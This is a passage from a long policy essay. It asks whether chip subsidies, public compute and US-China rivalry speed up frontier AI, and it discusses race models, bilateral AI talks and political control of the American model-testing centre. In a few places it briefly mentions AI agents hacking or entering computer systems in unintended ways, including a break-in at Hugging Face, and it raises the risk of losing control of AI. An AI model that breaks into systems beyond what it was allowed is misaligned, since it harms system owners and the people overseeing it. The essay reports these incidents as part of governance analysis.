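Research on subsidies abroad is even less informative about AI chips. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* examines a budget reform that led local governments to replace some subsidies with venture capital. Fewer new companies appeared afterwards, but their quality and innovation improved, and private venture investment rose. This is some evidence that state investment can attract private money instead of displacing it. But the study covers more than chips, and it compares one kind of state support with another, so it doesn't show what companies would have done without state support.

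A large subsidy does not guarantee that a factory gets built. Intel cancelled its planned factory in Magdeburg when its business was in trouble, even though Germany had set aside roughly €10 billion for it.

Relocation could still raise or lower total world supply. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, note the concern that chip subsidies move resources to less efficient firms, which would reduce what the world gets for its money. They also note that subsidies can have positive global effects in industries whose benefits cross borders.

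### A rough estimate

Commerce expects the projects it funded to raise the American share of the world's leading-edge logic chip production from zero in 2022 to 20% by 2030. If a quarter of that American production would not exist anywhere without the subsidies, they would raise world output of these chips by about 5%. If AI developers then got their usual share of the extra chips, and Gan's square-root rule held, AI progress would be about 2.6% faster, and a year's worth of progress would arrive nine days sooner.

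If all of the American production were additional, world output would be 25% higher and a year's progress would come more than five weeks sooner. That is a very generous upper limit for these projects, since TSMC had begun one of the factories before the Act. The estimate also assumes that memory and packaging keep up. The effect would build over several years, as new chips add to the stock that developers already use.

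A speedup of nine days would hardly matter to a safety institute. Five weeks a year would matter more, especially if the gains accumulated, but the institute would face most of the same pressure without the subsidies.

### Public money beside private money

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. By April 2026, the Commerce Department had paid chipmakers a total of $13.1 billion under the CHIPS Act, which is less than one week of the four companies' planned spending.

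This comparison understates the subsidies' importance, because the four companies mostly buy chips and the Act pays for making them. Chipmakers' own investment is a better comparison. In congressional testimony, Oxman (2026) said that semiconductor companies planned to invest about $1 trillion worldwide in new factories through 2030. The $31.7 billion of American awards equals about 3% of that. Adding the earlier rough estimate of the tax credit would raise the share to about a tenth, although the credit covers a somewhat different period.

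For a single American factory, the support is much larger. The typical award covers 14.2% of a project's expected capital cost. Adding a tax credit of 25% to 35% would bring federal support to between 39% and 49% of that cost if all the spending qualified. Support of that size can easily lead a company to build in Arizona instead of Taiwan. How many factories it builds worldwide depends more on how many chips it expects to sell.

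Public compute is also small compared with that of the largest developers. The biggest sites in the EU's gigafactory tender would have at least 100,000 processors when complete. Portugal has promised its bid a grid connection of roughly 250 megawatts, which is plausible for a site of that size. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Colossus 2 data centre was already running at about 946 megawatts in September 2026, nearly four times as much. The first gigafactories may not open until 2028.

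A gigafactory could still train a frontier model if one developer had most of it for several months. That would do more to help Europe catch up with existing models than to advance the world's frontier. The computing time that British start-ups have requested from Sovereign AI is far smaller and is split among many companies.

### Permits, power and tax

Governments can also speed up construction without paying for it. In 2024 Congress exempted some CHIPS Act projects from federal environmental review. Micron's New York factory still needed a review because the company wanted to fill in more than 200 acres of wetlands. Micron reportedly delayed the project after federal officials commented on its plans. The county government instead blamed the delay on shortages of labour and supplies, so an exemption alone might not have kept the factory on schedule.

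A lack of skilled workers can delay a factory as much as a lack of permits. TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025 because too few people there knew how to install the equipment, a problem that money for the building could not solve. Local unions objected to its plan to bring in workers from Taiwan, and the two sides did not reach an agreement until December 2023.

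Electricity is often what data centres are short of. Suppose an operator has bought 100,000 chips for $3.4 billion, at $34,000 each, the price of Nvidia's 2022 flagship, and has to wait a year for power. If the chips lose a fifth of their value in that year, the delay costs $680 million, roughly three times the EU's maximum contribution to a large gigafactory site in phase one. The operator can avoid part of that loss by ordering its chips later, but it still loses a year of sales.

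Grid connections, land and permits may therefore affect frontier AI more than grants do, because they help companies that already have money and customers. They also take effect sooner than a chip factory can. Some of this help only moves a data centre from one country to another, as with Britain's AI Growth Zones, but a data centre may also open earlier in a place with spare power.

Frontier developers benefit most directly from tax rules. The American budget law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers in the year they buy it. At a 21% tax rate and a 6% discount rate, deducting the cost immediately instead of evenly over five years is worth about $2.2 billion for every $100 billion of servers. If half of the four companies' planned spending for 2026 qualified, they would gain around $8 billion, about 60% of what the Commerce Department had paid chipmakers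 by April 2026. But a saving of 2% is unlikely to change how many chips they buy, because they already want more than they can get.

### Frontier, adoption or relocation

A subsidy can help produce stronger models than the world would otherwise have, spread the use of existing models, or move production from one place to another. Many programmes do more than one of these, so the table gives the most likely main effect of each.

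| Support | Likeliest main effect | Main limit on its effect at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| American grants and tax credits for leading-edge chips | Relocation, with some extra supply | Companies expected to finish most projects in 2027–2029 |
| Chinese funds for chip equipment | Stronger Chinese developers | Domestic toolmakers must succeed first |
| Chinese compute vouchers | Adoption | Each voucher is too small for frontier training |
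| EU gigafactories | European developers catching up | No winning bids yet |
| British public compute | Research and adoption | Many users share it |
| Grid connections and faster permits | Relocation, with some earlier openings | Developers still need chips |
| Adoption funds | Adoption | They pay for using models, not for training them |

China's chip support is the hardest to classify. An American developer can buy much the same chips whether Samsung makes them in Texas or South Korea. A Chinese developer that cannot buy the best foreign chips gains much more from a domestic factory, because the alternative may be an older chip or none at all. Chinese subsidies could therefore bring Chinese developers closer to the frontier without advancing it. That still matters for safety, since more companies would have models that need testing. However, RAND attributes most of China's progress so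 far to private companies.

Adoption spending can also help fund frontier AI indirectly. When a government pays a hospital to use a chatbot, the developer earns revenue that it can spend on its next model. The effect is probably small for now because the largest developers have far more private customers. It would be larger for a start-up whose main customer is the state.

### Why public support could still matter

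The best argument for taking the subsidies seriously is that they can increase the supply of chips. While chips are scarce, another $100 billion from a technology company mostly raises prices or takes chips from a rival until someone builds more capacity. A small subsidy that gets one more factory built could therefore add more compute than a much larger sum spent on buying chips. Chipmakers have reason to hesitate, because a factory costs billions and may open after demand has fallen, and public money takes on some of that risk.

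The claim that subsidies speed up frontier AI requires evidence that chipmakers are building fewer factories than AI developers would pay for, and that subsidies lead them to build more. TSMC's decision to bring its second Arizona factory forward suggests that strong demand can also speed up construction. But TSMC was already building there with public support, and without that support it might not have been building in the United States at all.

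Relocation also provides insurance. If a war or an earthquake stopped TSMC's production in Taiwan, factories in Arizona and Texas could maintain some supply. The subsidies would then have a large effect on the pace of AI, even if they had added nothing to world output before then. The value of this insurance depends on how likely such a disruption is and whether American factories could run without Taiwanese engineers and suppliers.

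Better data could settle much of the dispute over the American subsidies. The Commerce Department has estimates of how much money each company needed, and it knows which applicants it rejected. Researchers could compare companies that narrowly won an award with similar companies that narrowly missed, and check whether those that missed built elsewhere, built later or gave up. In June 2026, twelve companies had preliminary agreements but no final award. Two of them, Bosch and Powerex, had received final awards by mid-July. The other ten would make a useful comparison, but few of them make chips for AI.

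Studying world supply would require chipmakers' global investment plans from before and after the Act, and the share of each factory's output that goes into AI processors. Companies treat both as commercial secrets. Public compute is easier to study, because operators know who used the machines and for how long. If the EU and Britain published those records, anyone could see whether a developer had received enough computing time to train a frontier model.

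## Does rivalry between states turn subsidies into a race?

A chip subsidy that barely changes the pace of AI can still alarm a rival government. If the rival responds with its own programme and both sides then cut back on testing, the subsidies do more harm than they would through chip supply alone. Researchers have modelled such races, and the results depend heavily on who receives the subsidy and how hostile the competitors are.

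### A race between two states

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

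A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If all capabilities are public, the most capable team wins, and its safety level is s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If Δ is larger than e, the winner can be completely safe.

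Suppose one state has a capability of 0.8, the other has 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. The lead is 0.3, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. A higher level would give the laggard a reason to compete. If the leader chose 0.8, for example, its score would be 0, and the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.5. The laggard's payoff would then be almost 0.5, compared with 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 if it let the leader win. When the leader chooses 0.6, the laggard must lower its own safety below 0.3 to win. It has no reason to do so, because winning would pay slightly under 0.3 and losing pays 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

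Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss subsidies, so applying their model to subsidies is an inference. The simplest way to apply it is to assume that a subsidy adds 0.1 to a state's capability.

| Case | Leader | Laggard | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidies | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Both subsidise | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Only the leader subsidises | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
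| Only the laggard subsidises | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Both subsidise and enmity rises | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |

Equal subsidies cancel out, so both states spend money and the risk stays at 40%, unless the programmes also make the states more hostile. This result depends on subsidies adding the same amount to each state's capability. If they instead raised both capabilities by half, the lead would grow to 0.45 and the risk would fall to 10%. If the laggard gained more from each dollar because it could copy the leader, the risk would rise. The model also ignores timing, so a disaster in 2030 counts the same as one in 2050, although safety researchers would much prefer to have the extra twenty years.

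### A model built for subsidies

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies the effects of cheaper compute. Each competitor buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Performance is p = B·Xₚ^β, where Xₚ is the compute spent on performance. Safety is s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ), where Xₛ is the compute spent on safety and s is the odds that the competitor does not cause a disaster. A and B measure how productive the competitor is at safety and performance, α and β measure how much extra compute helps each, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. A competitor's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, so a competitor with lower performance can still win by luck.

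When the competitors are identical, cheaper compute for all of them lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β and raises it if θ is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and every competitor gets four times as much compute, divided as before, which doubles performance. At θ = 1, the odds of avoiding a disaster stay the same. At θ = 2, they halve, so a competitor's chance of avoiding one falls from 80% (odds of 4 to 1) to 67%. At θ = 0.5, the odds improve by about 40%.

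Whether equal subsidies are dangerous therefore depends on how much safety improves with compute, which nobody knows well. Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less research on this than on how performance improves with compute.

Their result for one-sided subsidies differs from the table above. Unless θ is low, a small subsidy to one competitor reduces safety at first. A disaster becomes very unlikely only if the subsidy is so large that the others can hardly compete, because the favoured competitor can then stop worrying about speed. This result fails if the competitor wants better AI for its own sake as well as to win, as governments that subsidise AI for economic growth clearly do.

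American and Chinese subsidies are far too small to force the other country out of the race, so the model provides no general grounds for reassurance about them. Jensen and colleagues also assume that whoever sets the price of compute wants to reduce the risk to everyone, whereas a real government usually subsidises its own industry. They reached their results by solving the model for many sets of numbers, not by mathematical proof.

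### When safety research pays for speed

Safety spending can fail in a race even if the research succeeds, because competitors may use the results to go faster. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model of this by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe. In the model, developers can get a more capable system by accepting more risk. A safety discovery makes every system less risky, but it also gives developers more reason to choose a more capable one.

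Suppose two states each use a system with a 10% risk of disaster, and researchers find a way to halve such risks. A more capable system that used to carry a 20% risk now carries 10%. If each state expects the other to switch to it, both may do so, and the risk is back at 10%. This is called risk compensation, and Modeling Cooperation compares it to the way seat belts can encourage riskier driving. Seat belts still save lives on balance, but competition between AI developers can cancel the whole safety gain.

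Safety research reduces risk when developers already use the most capable system they can build, since they can't switch to a more capable one. Research therefore helps most reliably when developers care least about safety. A large enough discovery also reduces risk, because developers reach the limit of what they can build before they use up the gain in safety. In the model, a discovery can also increase the overall danger, but only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers unlikely to hold in practice.

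Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), find a similar effect in races between states. When states are holding back from the riskiest technologies, work that makes those technologies safer does less good than expected and can even backfire.

Modeling Cooperation lists the absence of regulation among the factors that worsen risk compensation. A state that set a legal limit on risk could keep more of the benefit of its safety research, as long as it could measure the risk. Safety institutes could help measure it. But where testing is voluntary and nobody can block a release, a reassuring test result might lead a developer to release its next model sooner.

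### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Some supporters of racing argue that it is the safer policy because a country needs a large lead before it can stop to test its models. The formula s = Δ/e expresses the same idea. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a related argument in November 2026, when he said that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to Al Bayan's *ترامب وشي اتفقا على إبقاء قرارات الذكاء الاصطناعي العسكري بيد البشر*. He treats the lead itself as protection against the rival's AI, whether or not anyone uses it to allow time for testing.

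A lead increases safety only if it is over the nearest competitor. Suppose two American companies have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.75, a Chinese one has 0.5, and enmity is again 0.5. The leader is only 0.05 ahead of its nearest competitor, so the winner's safety level is only 0.1. A subsidy that adds 0.1 to both American companies' capabilities widens their lead over the Chinese company but leaves the risk at 90%. The American companies may be less hostile to each other than the two states are, which would lower the risk, but the subsidy still would not lower it further.

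*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also objects that a race leaves safety researchers less time with each AI system. They learn how to make AI safe partly by studying the latest systems and using them in their research. If a race doubles the pace of development, they have half as long with each system before a better one replaces it. Competition also gives developers a reason to move people and computing power from safety to capabilities.

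Suppose an American developer could reach a dangerous level of capability in four years at its normal pace or in two years by racing, and a Chinese rival will get there in two and a half. Racing gives the American developer a six-month lead. If the rival would have slowed down too, safety researchers lose up to a year and a half, even if the developer uses its whole lead for safety work. If the rival would have carried on regardless, it would have reached the dangerous level in two and a half years anyway, and racing gives the American developer six months to study a dangerous system before its rival has one. That could be valuable, but only if the developer pauses when it is ahead.

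The case for racing depends largely on whether a country's own pace affects its rival's. Lawfare published an argument that AI knowledge leaks and that competitors copy it rapidly. If so, an American breakthrough also speeds up Chinese developers, and part of the money spent on extending the American lead helps China catch up.

Keeping a rival behind may also make it reckless. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a trailing state that is only moderately hostile, or very far behind, does not use a risky technology until it catches up. A highly hostile state that is close behind cuts corners on safety, and the shared danger falls if it catches up. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, find that the danger is greatest when the leaders are level.

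Some experimental evidence supports the worry that laggards will neglect safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. This is only modest evidence about states, because governments have advisers, laws and more to lose than players in an experiment.

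### Is there one race, and are states running it?

In the models, the first to finish wins a prize. The Lawfare article objects that AI competition has no finish line and that military AI in particular keeps accumulating without a fixed end. If a state that comes second this year can still do well next year, it has less reason to accept a serious risk of disaster now.

Some people think the first state with AI far beyond human ability could gain a permanent advantage. Whether officials believe this affects their behaviour more than whether it is true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who consider falling behind unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI.

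In the models, each competitor is also a single decision-maker that chooses its own level of safety. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, thinks this poorly describes the United States and China. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he calls the narrative of a US-China race for global dominance "a fiction" in significant respects. He argues that its stronger forms come almost entirely from the West, and that the race to build human-level AI is mainly between American companies.

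Competition between AI companies can be dangerous even without government involvement. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn of firms racing towards human-level AI. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting the same resources among more firms in this model shifts them towards speed. A state that subsidises new entrants to increase competition could therefore make the race among companies less safe, even if no foreign rival reacts.

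States do have some control, though. In 2026 the American government temporarily blocked two Anthropic models and delayed one from OpenAI, which it would probably not have done if it cared only about staying ahead. China requires security assessments of generative AI, although they mostly concern political content.

It is also unclear whether the United States and China want the same thing. China's AI Plus programme is mainly about adoption, and its five-year plan mentions general AI only briefly, which supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. But China is also spending heavily on the chips that frontier models need, and a state-backed chip fund was in talks to invest in DeepSeek in 2026. US officials could reasonably see both as preparation for a race, whatever China intends.

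Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors think that companies helped spread the race narrative. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on their research, says that the biggest technology firms promote it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, for instance, cited the danger of Chinese dominance to argue against AI safety regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that this framing has led American politicians to sacrifice domestic rules, and it quotes senators from both parties who want to beat China. Because companies benefit from the claim, there is reason to check it against Chinese policy, though it may still be true.

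The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. Critics of the race framing agree that the companies are racing but disagree with him about the states. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on a Cambridge collection of essays whose contributors warn that the framing can become self-fulfilling. Subsidies can create a race between states in this way. If each government subsidises chips because it believes the other is racing, each gives the other stronger evidence for that belief.

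### Export controls and the subsidies they encourage

American export controls are the clearest example of one state's policy encouraging another's subsidies. From autumn 2022 the Biden administration issued two years of restrictions to cut Chinese companies off from advanced AI hardware and keep China's chip industry from making its own, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. In April 2025 the Trump administration also banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to sell in China under the earlier rules. The controls sent customers who could no longer buy from Nvidia to Chinese chipmakers and gave Beijing a stronger reason to finance those companies.

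China's spending fits this explanation. The third phase of the Big Fund, in 2024, was about as large as the first two combined, and it put more money into equipment and materials, where dependence on foreign suppliers is a weakness. Beijing later barred companies from buying certain Nvidia chips, and local governments offered cheap electricity to data centres that used Chinese ones. But the first two phases began before the US export controls of 2022, so the controls probably enlarged and redirected an existing policy.

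There is much less evidence that American subsidies respond to Chinese ones. Congress passed the CHIPS Act before the main export controls and almost two years before the third phase of the Big Fund in May 2024. If the two states were matching each other's programmes, American chip spending should have risen after that phase began. Congress did increase the chip tax credit in 2025. But Trump asked it to get rid of the CHIPS Act that same year, and the Commerce Department later cancelled most of the Act's research awards, both of which would be unlikely if the government were in a subsidy race.

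Washington has not consistently tried to maximise its lead either. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved large chip sales to Chinese buyers. In November Bessent spoke of a "paucity" of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 and attributed it to China's efforts to develop competing chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. If he is right, lifting an export control does not undo the subsidies that the control encouraged. The Chinese government now has domestic chipmakers to protect, and it has learned that Washington can cut off the supply again.

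### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The Chinese foreign ministry said Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to launch a dialogue on AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The two leaders formally established it at the White House in September, along with a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that the first talks were due in November. Bessent said they could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

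Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI must not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Neither Mint nor VOA mentions a separate session of the formal dialogue, and on 23 November the Washington think tank Brookings held an online event titled *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

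Incident alerts and human control of weapons don't require either country to develop AI more slowly, and keeping the most capable models from terrorists serves both. These are the easiest subjects for two rivals to agree on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

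Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen he rejected "anything to control or stifle" the technology, but also said "we have to be careful". The heads of the leading AI companies had endorsed a slower pace that September, so for a time they were publicly more willing to slow down than Trump was. This counts against the view that corporate lobbying is entirely to blame for the race.

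A shared view of the danger might change this. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, also summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, two firms choose how fast to advance while facing the same risk of disaster. They can race forever if the risk is low, but racing no longer makes sense for either if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. If states behave similarly, a safety institute that provides convincing evidence of danger could do more to slow a race than a treaty that neither side can check.

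Bessent expects the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would reveal testing methods and perhaps eventually results, which Armstrong and colleagues would consider dangerous to share. In their model, with two teams at maximum enmity and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average risk is 50% if nobody knows any team's capability and 67% if everybody knows every team's. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later found, according to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, that revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in very hostile races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Exchanging methods is the safer first step under either model, because each side can improve its tests without learning how far ahead the other is.

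Safety institutes have so far done most of their joint work without China. Their international network began with nine countries and the EU, and Britain's institute has worked with the American government to evaluate new models. Such cooperation can save money and improve tests, but these governments are mostly friendly and already had little reason to race each other. China's AI Safety and Development Association wants to take part in international work, but it does no testing itself.

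An incident channel would give the institutes a more specific job. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel would probably need technical staff, who could work through existing safety institutions or new regulators. Both governments would first have to make their big AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which are serious enough to share.

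## Does promoting AI weaken the body that tests it?

Anything that relies on a safety institute's findings, such as a channel between rival states for discussing AI incidents, is useful only if outsiders trust those findings. That trust is harder to earn when the institute belongs to a government that wants AI to grow. Outsiders cannot tell from the institute's budget whether ministers have replaced its director or withheld a report.

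### Five questions about independence

- Who appoints the head, and who can dismiss them? A director with a fixed term can report bad news without risking the job.
- Who can stop publication? If only ministers and the developer see a finding, they can ignore it without anyone else noticing.
- Must developers give access? Voluntary access gives the tester a reason to be lenient.
- Can findings delay a release? This mainly measures power, but a finding that can hold up a profitable product also attracts more pressure.
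- Does the parent department also promote AI? If it does, the officials who set the institute's tasks also have to answer for AI's growth.

Formal rules give only part of the answer, so the table also takes account of what governments have done.

| Question | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head? | Commerce Department, but the White House removed one director within days | No single head, since several institutions run tests | European Commission | Science department (DSIT) |
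| Who can stop publication? | White House officials did so in June 2026 | Probably the authorities above each institution | European Commission | Probably ministers, since the Institute is part of DSIT |
| Must developers give access? | No | Regulators can require assessments, mostly of content | Yes | No |
| Can findings delay a release? | Not directly, though Commerce can restrict a model through export controls | Yes for content, but no known test for dangerous capabilities | Mostly after release, when the AI Office can restrict or withdraw a model | No |
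| Does the parent promote AI? | Yes | Yes | Yes, and so does the AI Office itself | Yes |

All four parent bodies promote AI, but their testers have different protections from them. The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers but is the least separate from promotion, since some of its own units promote AI. The AI Act partly makes up for this with a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the office to a systemic risk.

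The British and American bodies have similar formal positions, but their governments treated them differently in 2026. White House officials stopped the American centre's reports, while the British prime minister asked his institute to publish its warning letter. British ministers could become less tolerant without changing any law.

### What happened to the American centre

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. He complained that national security had been used as a cover for "censorship and regulations." According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, the center's main role, which includes evaluating models and making voluntary agreements with companies, appeared to stay much the same.

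By March 2026, the centre's priorities put promotion first. Slides from NIST (2026) list five focus areas for the centre. The first two are the spread of AI through the American economy and an international environment that favours American AI. The others are tracking competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. None explicitly mentions finding dangerous capabilities in American models, although the centre continued to test those models.

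In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Burns's removal is weak evidence that promoting AI harms testing, because the quarrel was with one company. But it shows that a director can lose the job for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work.

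At the end of May, NIST also removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a separate group that began with about 200 industry partners. The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) reports that the group will now concentrate on innovation and adoption. Its six task groups still work on measurement and evaluation, so its daily work may have changed less than its purpose.

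In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which relies on unnamed sources. Officials had already made the centre remove an announcement of its work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

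Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more in model testing. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned instead that an overzealous testing process would slow deployment, whoever ran it. The halt therefore looks more like a struggle over who controls testing than an attempt to protect AI's growth. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, urged officials to preserve the centre's power. It may have valued competent testers, or preferred a civilian centre to security officials who might delay its products.

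The halt was partial. On 17 July NIST (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and found that it may resist some attacks better than other open-weight Chinese models. The centre has also issued guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing. But if it publishes results on Chinese models but not American ones, readers may reasonably suspect that it is helping to sell American AI. In August members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped.

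The centre's findings also seem to have mattered little in June, when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers because of new export controls (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The centre had apparently tested one of the models days earlier, but according to Transformer the decision resulted from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access.

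The centre got its present name in the autumn, after Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order praises the technology's "limitless opportunities", according to Tom's Hardware. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* explains that the new term legally covers the same technologies as the old one. The name of the centre that tests AI now includes a phrase the president chose to make AI sound more attractive.

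The renamed centre's evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks", and NIST gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. A narrow reading of that phrase could exclude loss of control over AI agents. But the July break-in at Hugging Face makes that risk hard to dismiss as speculative, and the centre does not appear to have dismissed it, judging by its guidance on incidents.

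Two former officials said in November that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The officials, who knew about the discussions, spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics feared that the administration might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The story does not identify any finding that the White House changed.

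The American record offers clearer evidence of political control than of damage from promotion. Subsidies could create another conflict of interest, because the Commerce Department also negotiated the government's large shareholding in Intel. Those shares might lose value if a safety finding reduced sales of AI chips. There is no evidence that the shareholding has affected a test, but a tester outside the department would be easier to believe.

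### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, after the summer's incidents with AI agents, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their AI from hacking or entering computer systems "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

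Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. It reports to him and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other three leaders run the Federal Trade Commission, the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's technology work. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, the testing centre's parent department.

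The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cyber, biological and control risks but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon official among its leaders, will set up a system for AI companies to report incidents. The Force warned them that it would not tolerate late reports.

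Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, proposed priorities for the White House AI task force that include self-regulation, the security of open-weight models and dialogue with China. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let industry leaders create their own body to set safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have a similar body, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair, supervises it and can overturn its decisions. An AI body without such a supervisor would be much weaker.

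So far, the Force has mainly set dates for carrying out the accord. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have board committees review their compliance by then.

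These deadlines make the accord easier to check, but the companies choose the auditors. The Associated Press points out that the companies can also limit an outside evaluator's access or end the arrangement. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what government testing is for if the largest companies set up their own evaluations. One answer is that a public tester could compare all the companies by the same method and check the auditors' work, although the published milestones don't assign this work to the centre.

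### The case for staying close to power

Some people think moving closer to the president could give the American centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June partly support this view, because the centre could test an Anthropic model and still have little say in what happened to it, and more distance from the White House would not have fixed that.

Britain's experience also supports keeping the testing body close to government. Jade Leung, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. According to Transformer, the Institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart. These connections did not stop the Institute from warning the prime minister in November 2026.

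But a testing body can have access to a leader without being controlled by one. Leung can give the prime minister a finding early, which helps the Institute, and still publish it. In the American case, the people whose attention would help the centre had already shown that they could dismiss its director and stop its reports. They also have a strong interest in good news. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says the country is in a race for super intelligence and promises to win it.

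Secrecy is easier to justify in cybersecurity than in most fields, because a report on how a model broke into a system could help criminals do the same. But the danger of publishing certain details is a poor reason to withhold whole assessments indefinitely. Security researchers commonly tell the software's maker first and publish later, often after 90 days. A testing centre could similarly publish a model's overall score and hold back the method. It could also give congressional committees a classified version, so that someone outside the administration could check it.

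A security focus also narrows the range of risks that officials consider. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that this focus overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Testing whether a hiring system treats applicants fairly does not require the secrecy that a hacking test may need.

### Britain changes "Safety" to "Security"

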